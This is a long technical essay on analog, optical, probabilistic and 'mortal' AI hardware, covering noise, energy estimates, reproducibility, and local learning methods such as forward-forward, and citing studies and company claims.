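Every column of an array needs an analog-to-digital conversion, and converters use a lot of power. The best fast converters in Lundberg's 2002 survey used more than 100,000 times the thermal minimum for 6 bits. Designers spread the energy of each conversion over many rows. If one conversion took 2,000 fJ, it would add about 31 fJ per multiplication in a column with 64 rows and only about 2 fJ in a column with 1,024 rows. But wires have resistance, so large arrays lose some of the voltage, and the sums become less accurate.

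The cells also introduce errors. To write a weight, the chip adjusts a cell, reads its conductance and repeats until the value is close enough. The remaining error, called programming noise, was the largest source of noise on a 64-core chip that IBM built. Better procedures can reduce it. *High Precision Close to Analog Programming of PCM Cells* describes one that reached 10.5 bits of precision on a test chip from STMicroelectronics by accumulating several readings when checking each cell.

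After programming, the conductance of phase-change cells slowly falls. If all four cells in the earlier example lost 10%, the outputs would fall from 8 and 6 to 7.2 and 5.4, and the chip could correct them by dividing by 0.9. If the two cells in the first column instead lost 5% and 15%, no single factor would correct that column's output for all inputs. With inputs of 2 and 1, the output would be 7.4 instead of 8 and would need to rise by 8%. With inputs of 1 and 2, it would be 6.25 instead of 7 and would need to rise by 12%.

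Calibration can correct each column's constant errors of scale and offset, but not random programming errors, noise that varies from one reading to the next, or changes over time (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, *Analog Foundation Models*, 2025).

Another remedy is to use parts that vary less, such as metal capacitors. Their capacitance depends mainly on their shape, which factories control well. Murmann gives a typical variation of 1% or better, even for very small capacitors. Independent errors partly cancel, so in a column of N cells with two-valued signals, the total error is about 1% × √N of one step. The error would reach a full step only with more than 10,000 cells.

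Noise-aware training helps the network tolerate the remaining errors. Software adds random errors to the weights during training, so the network learns solutions that still work when the weights are slightly wrong. In 2021, Spoon, Tsai and colleagues used this method to counter noise and drift in phase-change memory in *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*. Their work suggested a way to match the accuracy of ordinary software on BERT, an early language model, with attention still computed digitally.

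### Language models on noisy arrays

Büchel and colleagues at IBM extended noise-aware training to more recent models. They had each model generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy to match the original's predictions on that text while software added noise to the copy's weights. They also trimmed the largest weights after every step, which helped even more than the noise. Trimming helps because the largest weight has to use the highest conductance available. If that weight is 10 and a typical weight is 1, the typical cell uses only a tenth of its range, and its signal is weak compared with the noise. Trimming the largest weight to 4 lets the typical cell use a quarter of the range.

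Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has more than 3 billion weights, averaged 70.0% on nine sets of questions in ordinary digital form. With noise like that of IBM's 64-core chip, its average fell to 62.0% without noise training and to 66.2% with it. School mathematics scores fell most, from 79.9% to 58.5% without the training and to 71.4% with it. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 45.5% to 35.7% on average, and noise training raised that to 40.9%.

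These results come from simulations, not measurements on an analog chip. The simulations used a statistical model of the chip's noise and kept attention in 16-bit digital arithmetic. Training Phi-3-mini with this method took considerable computing, about 230 hours on 96 older GPUs. When Büchel and colleagues simply rounded the noise-trained weights to 4 bits for a digital chip, the model scored 66.6%, slightly more than on the simulated analog hardware. Anyone who can accept that loss of accuracy can therefore also save energy with low-precision digital arithmetic, which is repeatable.

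Training all the weights of a large model takes a lot of computation, so other researchers leave the weights on the array unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports results from this method on Llama 3.1 8B. Under simulated noise, the model scored 38.0% on a reasoning test, nearly 30 points below its digital counterpart. Training an adapter raised the score to 70.7%, but training also improved the digital model, which stayed about 15 points ahead. Averages over many tests can therefore hide larger losses on tasks that need several steps of reasoning.

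*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) addresses a problem with adapters that are themselves analog. A cell has a limited number of levels, and a typical training step may call for a change much smaller than one level. If every step calls for a tenth of a level and changes that small are dropped, the cell's value never changes. The paper's method adds up the small changes and adjusts the cell once the total is large enough. It also reshapes the inputs to reduce multiplication errors, which improved training under noise on models with about 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

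Attention is harder to move into analog memory. A language model must store new numbers for every token it reads or writes, and phase-change cells rewrite too slowly and wear out too quickly for this. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit designed around gain cells, which store each number as charge on a capacitor. Gain cells are fast to write, but in the standard silicon version the charge leaks away within several milliseconds. The circuit uses only 4 bits for its inputs, 3 for stored values and 5 for outputs. It passes signals from the first multiplication to the second as pulses of varying length, so it needs no conventional analog-to-digital converter.

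Leroux and colleagues estimated that their circuit would use up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU, with up to 100 times less delay, for attention alone. They measured the GPUs but simulated their own circuit. They also adapted GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, to the design, and the adapted model performed close to the original on most tests. In their 2024 preprint, the exception was predicting the last word of a passage, where the adapted model got 27.9% right and the original 32.6%. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how much precision attention needs in a leading model.

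### Computing with light

Microsoft has built and tested a small analog computer that multiplies with light, described in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025). The brightness of 16 tiny lamps represents the inputs. Each lamp shines along one row of a panel whose pixels dim the light according to the weights, and detectors add up the light from each column. Analog electronics process the totals and send them back to the lamps. The signals go round this loop about every 20 nanoseconds until they settle, and the settled values are the answer. The design resembles the older style of analog computing that Ulmann and colleagues describe, in which engineers wire a circuit that obeys the equation they want to solve.

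The loop limits the build-up of noise. Suppose each pass replaces a signal s with 0.5s + 1. The signal approaches 2 from any starting value, because each pass halves its distance from 2. If each pass also adds a random error of typically 0.01, the total error never disappears, but it levels off at about 0.012. In the earlier chain of 100 analog stages, where nothing pulled the signal back, errors of the same size added up to 0.1.

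The machine holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision and can handle 4,096 by running 16 small networks one after another. In measurements with 256 weights, it sorted pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and gave the same label as a digital simulation of itself for 99.8% of them. A digital computer did much of the computation. The digital layer that prepared each picture had 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part. The signals could settle in 180 nanoseconds, but the researchers sampled them for 6,400 nanoseconds to reduce the effect of noise. When the task was to draw a smooth curve, they had to average up to 11 runs.

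Kalinin and colleagues project that a machine with 100 million weights would consist of 25 optical modules, use 800 watts and perform 500 trillion operations per second per watt, counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. They give at most 4.5 trillion for the latest GPUs at the same precision. Nobody has yet built an optical machine of this size, which would hold about 400,000 times as many weights as the present one.

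According to *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, processors from Lightmatter and Lightelligence encode the inputs in light, add up the results electronically, and achieve near-digital precision.

### What a whole machine saves

Commercial chips show how much of an array's advantage remains in a complete product. EnCharge, a company founded on research at Princeton, makes the EN100, which computes with charge on capacitors. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) gives the company's figures as 200 trillion operations per second at about 8.25 watts, which is 24 trillion per watt, or about 41 fJ per operation. That is more than five times the 4.5 trillion per watt that Kalinin and colleagues give for GPUs, but EnCharge hasn't said what precision its figure assumes, so the two may not be comparable. Murmann's figure for specialized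 digital units, 150 to 200 fJ per multiplication and addition, works out to 10 to 13 trillion operations per watt, but it excludes the rest of the chip. By November 2026 EnCharge had published no benchmarks, price or shipping date.

EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, says published chips of this type perform 150 trillion operations per watt, counting the multiplications alone. If the arrays in the EN100 are that efficient, they use 1.3 of its 8.25 watts, and the rest goes to memory, control and moving data.

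Memory can also limit the chip's speed. The EN100 has 32 gigabytes of memory next to its arrays and can read 68 gigabytes per second. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights takes up 7 gigabytes. Peddie calculates that the chip can produce at most about 10 tokens per second if it has to read all the weights for each token. A digital chip with the same memory would have the same limit.

The general rule is simple. If multiplication accounts for a fraction f of a machine's energy and becomes s times cheaper, the machine's total energy falls to this fraction of what it was:

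(1 − f) + f/s

With f = 0.6 and s = 20, the total is 0.4 + 0.03 = 0.43, so the machine uses 2.3 times less energy. If multiplication used no energy, the factor would be only 2.5.

Mythic makes an analog chip that stores weights in flash memory cells. In *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026), its chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, explains that the chip can only multiply matrices, which he puts at 95% of the problem, and that Mythic chose the digital designer Videantis as a partner for the rest. The interview mentions a potential 100-fold improvement over GPUs. But if multiplication also took 95% of the energy, and analog arrays cut that share 100-fold, the whole machine would use only about 17 times less energy unless the digital part also improved.

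Leroux and colleagues' attention circuit has the same limit. By the preprint's estimate, each attention head (one of the parallel units that compute attention) uses 6.1 billionths of a joule per token, of which digital control and routing take 4. Analog arrays that used no energy would therefore cut the total by at most about a third.

A factor of 2.3 is still much more than the 5% to 20% overhead of getting deterministic answers from digital chips. The energy argument against deterministic hardware therefore depends on whether analog arithmetic keeps its advantage in a complete machine, at the precision AGI would need. So far, the largest claimed savings come from projections and simulations, or from figures for a single part of the machine.

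### What remains reproducible

Converting the result to digital form doesn't make an analog chip deterministic. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that noise can still change the last bit of the output, although this doesn't necessarily make the network less accurate. The bit can change when a value is close to a rounding boundary, like the 0.65 volts in the earlier example.

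The formula relating precision to energy can be used to estimate how often two readings of the same value round to different steps. In a circuit that only just meets the limit, thermal noise is as large as the rounding error, with a standard deviation of about 0.29 of a step. Two readings then differ by about a third of a step on average, so the chance that a rounding boundary falls between them is about one in three. Reducing the noise to a tenth lowers the chance to about 3% but takes 100 times the energy, and some of a layer's thousands of outputs would probably still differ between runs. Lowering the chance to one in a million would take about 100 billion times the original energy.

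Engineers can make the results more consistent by averaging repeated runs. Averaging 11 runs cuts noise by a factor of about 3.3, but takes 11 times as long as a single run. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* proposes letting software choose the precision of each operation, so the chip uses extra energy only where the network is sensitive to noise. Neither method makes two runs bitwise identical.

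Analog chips still allow some reproducibility. Engineers can train a network on digital hardware and load the same weights file onto any number of analog chips, which isn't possible when learning is tied to one device. Other laboratories can also confirm a chip's average accuracy.

Safety test results are harder to transfer from one analog chip to another. Büchel and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini on a set of harmful requests under ten random patterns of programming noise, much like loading the same weights onto ten chips. The digital model refused 82% of the requests. With noise but without noise-aware training, the model refused 73% on average, varying by about 7 percentage points between patterns. After noise-aware training, it refused 81%, varying by 2.5 points. Developers would therefore need to test a model on several chips before release and test it again as the cells drift.

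## Chips that use random noise on purpose

Noise makes an analog chip's answers slightly wrong, and reducing it takes energy. Designers of probabilistic chips try to use the noise instead. Language models pick words at random and many image generators start from random dots, so these designers think it is wasteful to suppress physical noise in a chip and then imitate noise in software. In *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (2026), Patrick Coles of Normal Computing, a company that makes such chips, writes that a conventional chip uses energy to suppress its own noise, more to calculate pseudo-random numbers, and more again to keep its parts in step. Normal Computing's main rival, Extropic, starts from a similar premise. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes a chip that takes in the parameters of a probability distribution and outputs random samples from it.

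### Sampling with two coupled bits

Engineers call the randomly flipping circuit in such a chip a probabilistic bit, or p-bit. Its two values here are +1 and −1, and in a network, the voltage that sets the chance of each depends on the bit's neighbours:

P(xᵢ = +1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)))

Here hᵢ is the bit's own bias, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its coupling to neighbour j. A positive coupling makes two bits tend to agree.

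Suppose two bits, a and b, have no bias and a coupling of ln 2, or about 0.69. If b is +1, a has a chance of 1 / (1 + ¼), or 80%, of becoming +1 at its next update. If b is −1, a has an 80% chance of becoming −1. The same rule applies to b. The pair starts with a at +1 and b at −1, and each round updates a and then b:

| | Both +1 | Both −1 | a = +1, b = −1 | a = −1, b = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
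| Start | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| After 1 round | 16% | 64% | 4% | 16% |
| After 2 rounds | 31% | 49% | 8% | 12% |
| After 3 rounds | 37% | 43% | 9% | 11% |
| In the long run | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |

The long-run probability of each pattern is proportional to e^(Jab), which is 2 when the bits agree and ½ when they don't. The values for the four patterns add up to 5, so each pattern in which the bits agree has probability 2/5, and each of the other two has probability 0.5/5. The circuit never calculates these probabilities, because each bit only follows its local rule. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling, and it also works for a network of 1,000 bits, which has far too many patterns to list. Training adjusts the biases and couplings until the network's common patterns resemble the training examples.

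Strong couplings make sampling slow. If two bits each copied the other 99.9% of the time, a pair at +1 would need about 1,000 updates on average to switch to −1, although both states are equally likely in the long run. A network trained on pictures of dogs and aeroplanes has the same problem, since it must pass through unlikely patterns to get from a dog to an aeroplane.

### Extropic's estimate and its chips

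*An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025) describes Extropic's way around this problem, which is to chain several networks together. The first makes a pattern of random dots slightly more orderly, and each later one removes more of the noise. Because each network makes only a small change, it is easy to sample from.

They tested the method on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, which they reduced to black and white. Each network was typically a 70-by-70 grid of p-bits, and the largest chain had eight networks and about 50,000 p-bits in all. They estimated that a chip of this design could match the picture quality of models on a GPU using about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

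This figure comes from a simulation on GPUs combined with a model of the chip's energy use. The team had built and measured only the random-bit circuit, which took about 100 nanoseconds to produce a new value. They estimated that updating one p-bit once, including communication with its neighbours, would use 2 femtojoules. Eight networks of 4,900 p-bits, each updated 250 times, would use about 20 billionths of a joule per picture. The GPU estimate favoured the GPU because it assumed the manufacturer's stated efficiency.

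The saving was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. There the team combined p-bits with an ordinary neural network and matched a conventional generator whose network was ten times as large. The smaller network still has to run on ordinary hardware, so the combined system would use about a tenth of the conventional generator's energy.

Extropic has since shipped dozens of desktop systems built around its first chip, X0, which has only a few probabilistic circuits. In *From One to One Billion* (2026), the company announced a much larger chip, Z1, and said its design was ready for manufacture. Z1 has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 others, and the company says the chip will update them more than 50 million times a second on less than a watt. Customers are due to get early access in 2027. In July 2026, the company announced a letter of intent with the US Department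 of Commerce for up to $75 million in funding (Extropic, 2026).

Z1's energy use is still an estimate. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) assumes 13 fJ per sample, up from 2 fJ in the 2025 paper. The two figures may not cover the same circuits, but if the rest of the earlier calculation stayed the same, the energy saving on clothing pictures would fall from 10,000-fold to about 1,500-fold.

### Normal Computing's chips

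Normal Computing's first machine had eight analog circuits on a board. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) reports using it to draw samples from bell curves and invert small matrices. The researchers set the circuits' capacitors to represent a matrix, injected noise, and measured how the voltages varied together. In the simplest case, a circuit set to represent 4 has a voltage variance of ¼, which is the inverse of 4. The noise came from a pseudo-random generator on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a digital chip whose circuits users can reconfigure.

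The company's first custom chip, CN101, dates from mid-2025 and is entirely digital. Kamal and Pedram (2026) explain in *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* that the chip represents numbers as streams of random bits. A stream in which 30% of the bits are 1 stands for 0.3. A single logic gate can multiply two such streams if they are independent. For example, if the streams stand for 0.5 and 0.6, both are 1 about 30% of the time. Counting 1,000 bits gives this answer with a typical error of 0.014, and halving the error takes 4,000 bits.

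CN101 gets its randomness from pseudo-random generators, one in each artificial neuron, rather than from heat. Engineers could in principle repeat a run by restarting the generators from the same values. But Coles says that parts of the chip run on independent clocks, and small differences in timing might still change the result.

CN101 has generated handwritten digits on one chip and CIFAR-10 pictures on six. The pictures differed from those of an ordinary digital calculation by a pixel error of about 0.06. Coles also reports that running all hundred layers at once took 62 times fewer clock cycles than running them in sequence, but gives no energy figure. ARIA, a British government agency that funds the work, presents a 1,000-fold gain as a target in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026).

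In August 2025, Normal Computing planned to follow CN101 in 2026 with CN201, a chip for high-resolution images. *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* (Goldman, 2026) reported new investment in the company in March 2026. By 3 December 2026, the company's posts included no announcement of CN201. Its latest project was Monad, a language-model accelerator that AI agents designed in about 40 days and that runs on an FPGA. Coles says the company now concentrates on language models.

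### How much energy random numbers use

Large models use very little of their energy for generating random numbers. A language model with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations for each token. Picking the token takes one random number, which a digital chip can generate in perhaps 100 operations, or less than a hundred-millionth of the total. Some software draws a separate random number for every entry in the vocabulary. With 128,000 entries, that would still be less than 0.1% of the operations.

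Adding noise also takes a small share of the operations in a typical image generator. If its network has a billion weights and uses each at least once per step, a step takes at least 2 billion operations. Adding fresh noise to 16,384 numbers would take about 1.6 million, again less than 0.1%. Some generators need even less randomness. Kamal and Pedram's design starts from random noise and then follows a fixed path to the finished picture in four steps.

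Other models use much more randomness. A network of p-bits does almost nothing except draw random bits, and a Bayesian neural network, which estimates how uncertain its answers are, may draw a new value for every weight. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) argues that today's balance between calculation and sampling in image generators reflects the hardware available. If sampling took very little time and energy, designers could use more of it and perhaps manage with smaller networks. Whitelam (2025), in *Generative thermodynamic computing*, replaces the neural network with a noisy physical system whose natural motion turns noise into a picture, but has shown this only in digital simulation.

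So the potential saving depends on changing the models, and the two companies disagree about whether to ask users to do that. Coles criticizes p-bits because they require newly trained models, and wants to run existing models on hardware that tolerates noise. Coles also says moving weights from memory takes most of the resources used to generate text, so Normal Computing plans to calculate inside the memory with noisy analog circuits. Its argument for language models is therefore mostly the argument for analog multiplication, and the savings again depend on precision and the rest of the machine.

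### From small pictures to language

Extropic's Z1T, a small four-layer language model for the Z1 chip, is the most direct test of whether the savings carry over to language. Each output of a layer depends on only four inputs instead of all 512. Extropic replaced the usual attention and normalization steps with ones that suit the chip and assigned the remaining work to an FPGA.

The model mostly doesn't use the p-bits' randomness. It averages 32 samples from each p-bit to approximate a deterministic function. Each extra bit of precision takes four times as many samples, just as it takes four times the energy in an analog circuit limited by thermal noise.

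Extropic estimates that Z1 and the FPGA would use 0.29 microjoules per token. An Nvidia H100 would use 4.1 microjoules at its theoretical peak and 40.9 at a more realistic 10% of peak, so the estimated saving is between 14-fold and 139-fold. These figures leave out the energy needed to move data between Z1 and the FPGA. They also assume that the H100 runs a dense version of the model, with all the connections that Z1T omits, though a smaller dense model might perform as well with less energy. Extropic extrapolates that Z1T would need about ten times as much training computation as GPT-2 to reach the same accuracy.

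The comparison also leaves out the last step for both systems, which is scoring every entry in the model's vocabulary. This step takes about 26 million multiplications (50,257 entries times 512 numbers each), more than twice as many as the rest of the dense model. Running it on the FPGA would raise the Z1 system's energy from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules per token. Running it on an H100 would use about 9 microjoules, at Extropic's figure for that chip's peak efficiency. If both systems ran the last step on an H100, the totals would be about 9.4 microjoules with Z1 and 13.2 without it, only a 1.4-fold difference.

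The last step takes a smaller share of the work in a large model, so Z1 might save more there. But Extropic has given no energy estimate for a large language model, and it extrapolates accuracy from models much smaller than current ones.

### Physical noise and seeded generators

A seeded generator can do nearly everything physical noise can. Cryptographers design generators whose output no practical program should be able to distinguish from true randomness. If an AI system worked noticeably better with physical noise than with one of these generators, running the system would distinguish the two, and the generator would be broken. Nobody has proved that unbreakable generators exist, but much of modern encryption relies on them.

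A secret seed must come from physical noise, because a predictable seed makes the whole series predictable, as happened with the faulty Debian keys. But 256 random bits are enough, and an ordinary computer can collect them from a small noise source. Physical noise also has flaws. If a chip rereads a p-bit too soon, the new value tends to match the old one, and manufacturing differences make some p-bits slightly favour one value.

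Complexity theorists also ask whether random choices let a computer solve problems that it couldn't otherwise solve in a reasonable time. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a deterministic program can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. BPP is the class that a program with random bits can solve within the same kind of limit, with at most a one-in-three chance of error, which repeated runs can make tiny. Most theorists expect the two classes to be equal. Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved in 1997 that they are equal if certain problems require extremely large digital circuits, but nobody has proved that those problems do. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Scott Aaronson, November 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a similar result for arithmetic, known as VP ≠ VNP, both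 with versions for the proof checker Lean. The result is that the permanent of a large matrix, a relative of the determinant, can't be computed with a reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. Earlier work by Valentine Kabanets and Impagliazzo connects such results to faster deterministic ways of testing whether an algebraic formula always equals zero, for which the best general method uses random numbers. But VP ≠ VNP isn't known to imply that P equals BPP, so that question remains open. Even a proof that they are equal wouldn't show which kind of chip uses less energy, because the deterministic program could still be much slower.

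An auditor who has a pseudorandom generator's seed can replay every random choice, but can replay physical noise only if someone recorded it. If all of Z1's p-bits update 50 million times a second, a complete record would take up about 1.7 terabytes per second, whereas a 256-bit seed takes up 32 bytes. Engineers can also build p-bits from digital circuits. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, from UC Santa Barbara, describes a machine made of 18 FPGAs. With seeded generators and a fixed order of updates, such a machine could replay its samples exactly, but it would lose the energy savings that designers hope to get from physical noise.

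## Hardware whose knowledge cannot be copied

An engineer can load one weights file onto any number of digital chips, or analog ones with some loss of accuracy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has described machines that would each learn to exploit the peculiarities of their own circuits, so one machine's weights would be of little use on another. Hinton calls this mortal computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

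### Hinton's argument

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, sets out the argument in the abstract of a talk:

1. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on different machines, so the model survives the loss of any one of them.
2. This requires a lot of energy and precise manufacture.
3. A machine that learns what to do could drop the separation between software and hardware. It could use very low-power analog circuits and learn to exploit their quirks.
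4. It would need a learning procedure that works without a good model of those circuits.
5. Its knowledge would die with it. Another machine could acquire that knowledge only by imitating its outputs, which is slow.
6. Digital copies can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. They can also use backpropagation, the standard training method, which scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

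Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. An earlier version of the argument, in the Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), reaches the same conclusion. Both are forecasts, and neither recommends mortal hardware for AGI. *Mortal Computation* (2023), by other researchers, extends the idea of mortal hardware by combining it with thermodynamics and the philosophy of life and death, and proposes it as a foundation for machines modelled on living things.

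Experiments support the third step. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026), researchers trained a network in software and copied its weights into analog circuits whose transistors switched on at slightly different voltages. With a mismatch of 1.3 millivolts, the network was right 93.3% of the time. At 5 millivolts, which represented smaller transistors, the median accuracy over ten random patterns of mismatch was 76.7%, and the worst circuit's was 53%. The researchers then continued training the four worst circuits, using corrections measured on the circuits themselves. Their accuracy rose from 53–63% to 88–96%. Manufacturers could therefore tolerate less precise parts if every device did some learning of its own.

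The energy saving is less certain, because each mortal machine has to be trained separately. Suppose training a digital model takes 10 gigawatt-hours, and 1,000 machines then run copies of it. If 1,000 mortal machines each learned from scratch using a hundredth of that energy, their training would take 100 gigawatt-hours in total, ten times as much. Mortal hardware makes more sense where a job needs few machines, or where each needs little training.

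### Copying weights and imitating outputs

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in each of three digital copies of a model. Training each copy on different data gives proposed changes of +0.03, −0.01 and +0.04. The average is +0.02, so all three copies set the weight to 0.52, and each learns from the others' data.

On mortal hardware, the same weight has different effects on different devices. Suppose device A makes every signal 10% stronger than its weight specifies, and device B makes it 20% weaker. To get an overall strength of 0.88, A learns a weight of 0.8 and B learns 1.1. If B copies A's weight, its strength falls to 0.64. If both use the average weight, 0.95, neither gets 0.88. Calibration could correct this simple difference in scale, but a machine that exploits its quirks may depend on many differences that nobody has measured.

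Mortal machines would have to teach one another through their outputs, as people do. Hinton estimates that a sentence of human language carries about 100 bits of information. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes his estimate that digital copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits each time they average their weights. That equals ten billion sentences, which would take a person almost 1,600 years to take in at one sentence every five seconds, day and night. A link carrying 100 billion bits per second between two computers could transfer one bit per weight in ten seconds, or 16 bits per weight in just under three minutes.

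These figures measure how much data travels, not how much the receiver learns. Engineers can often round a model's weights to 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, so many of the bits in a 16-bit weight matter little. A sentence can also teach a lot to someone who already knows the subject.

More importantly, machines can imitate one another without using sentences. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Hinton describes distillation, which trains one network (the student) to mimic the predictions of another (the teacher). It works even if the two networks work quite differently inside, and Hinton thinks the Chinese company DeepSeek probably trained its models this way from larger ones. The student can learn from the teacher's score for every possible next word, as well as from the word the teacher picks. With a vocabulary of 128,000 entries, naming one word takes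 at most 17 bits, but listing all the scores at 16 bits each takes about two million. Most of those scores add little, but the full list still contains much more information than the word alone.

An analog machine with a digital output could therefore train another machine far faster than one person can teach another. The second machine would still have to work through the examples and adjust its own circuits, whereas a digital copy is ready as soon as the file arrives. Digital copying still has a large advantage, but comparing analog training to human speech exaggerates it.

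### Why backpropagation needs to know the hardware

Hinton explained to Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, how a network could learn by trial and error. The software makes one connection slightly stronger, runs a few hundred examples, and keeps the change if the answers improve. This works on any hardware because it only requires checking the results. But a network with a billion connections would need a billion trials to adjust every connection once.

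Backpropagation calculates all the adjustments together. It compares the network's output with the desired one and sends the error backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. This makes it about a billion times faster than trial and error for a network of this size.

The calculation depends on knowing what each part of the network does to a signal. Suppose an input x passes through a connection of weight w, and a circuit then turns the product, wx, into an output f(wx). By the chain rule of calculus, a small increase in w changes the output at this rate:

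x × f′(wx)

Here f′ is the slope of f, or how steeply the circuit's output rises with its input. Suppose the designers believe the output rises until wx reaches 1 and then falls, but on one chip it starts to fall at 0.9. If x is positive and wx is 0.95, the software will increase w to raise the output, but the output will fall.

In a deep network, the slopes of successive layers multiply, so their errors multiply too. If the software overestimates every slope by 10%, its estimate for a connection 50 layers back will be about 117 times too large. Dedicated analog circuits can do the backward calculation, but Ulmann and colleagues note that mismatched parts make the results inaccurate.

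An approximate model of the hardware may be enough if the software checks it against the real device. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) describes physics-aware training, in which signals go forward through the physical system and a digital model calculates only the corrections. The method measures the error from the real output, so faults in the model do less damage than they would if all training took place in simulation. It still requires a reasonably good model of each device.

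### Learning one layer at a time

Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm in 2022 to train a network without sending errors backwards. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that the algorithm replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one with good data and the other with bad. To teach a network to read digits, engineers might show it a picture of a 7 with the label "7", then the same picture with the label "3".

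Each layer has its own goal, which is to respond strongly to good examples and weakly to bad ones. A common measure of the response, called goodness, is the sum of the squares of the layer's signals. The layer compares its goodness, G, with a threshold, θ, and the probability it assigns to the example being good is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(G − θ)))

Suppose the threshold is 4. If a good example produces signals of 1 and 2, the goodness is 1² + 2² = 5 and the probability is 73%. If a bad example produces signals of 1.5 and 1, the goodness is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 and the probability is 32%. Training adjusts the layer's weights to push the 73% up and the 32% down. To classify a new picture, the network can try each label and choose the one with the highest goodness.

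Since no error passes back from later layers, a layer can learn without information about the circuits after it. Training still depends on how the layer's weights affect its own signals, but that can be measured directly. *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks* (2023) used a version of the algorithm to train several wave-based physical systems to recognize vowels and images, without a detailed model of the systems. In *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026) also measure how the result changes when many weights shift slightly together, which takes only forward passes. They tested this on a simulated optical network.

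### How well forward-forward scales

Forward-forward does well on easy tasks. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) found that it roughly matched backpropagation at recognizing clothing and handwritten digits, but needed much more training and energy to do so.

The original forward-forward algorithm classified about 59% of CIFAR-10's small photographs correctly, some 35 percentage points less than backpropagation. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) reports 91.8% with an improved version. Matching networks that Chen trained with backpropagation beat one form of the new method by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and by 5.9 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. On artificial data, forward-forward instead did better relative to backpropagation as the number of categories grew. Chen therefore warns against judging the method by artificial tests.

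The gap was larger on ImageNet-100, a set of bigger photographs in a hundred categories, where Chen's method got 49.4% right and a network trained with backpropagation got 75.6%. The two networks had different designs, so the learning method may explain only part of the difference. Chen's result is probably not the limit, since *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) had already reached 51.6% on the full ImageNet collection, which has a thousand categories.

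*The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) gives two reasons why the method falls further behind as networks get deeper. All the layers learn at the same time, so each adapts to signals from a layer below that is also changing. Because every layer is trained on the same simple objective, deep layers also tend to respond to different inputs in much the same way, so they add little new information. Backpropagation avoids this because each layer receives corrections based on the error in the final output. The paper's mathematical guarantees apply only while the weights stay close to their starting values, and they give an upper limit on the error, so they don't prove that the gap is unavoidable.

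Forward-forward should also save memory, because a computer needn't store every layer's signals for a backward pass. Chen found no such saving on an 8-gigabyte graphics card. Backpropagation used 4.18 gigabytes and processed 157 images per second when it handled the images in small groups, while forward-forward used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138.

*Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) says that local learning needn't match backpropagation exactly if the hardware is efficient enough, but that nobody knew whether it could come close beyond small laboratory demonstrations. The newer results don't settle this, because they come from image classification on digital computers, and even there local learning tends to fall further behind backpropagation as the task gets harder.

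### Doubts about parallel learning and backpropagation

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, has criticized Hinton's claims about parallel learning and backpropagation. Those claims support the view that digital machines are the better learners, and there are reasons to question both.

Adding copies has diminishing returns. If 1,000 copies each estimate the best change to a weight from different examples, averaging their estimates reduces the random error by a factor of only about 32, the square root of 1,000. The model then takes a single step that is more accurate, but this improves it much less than 1,000 steps in a row would.

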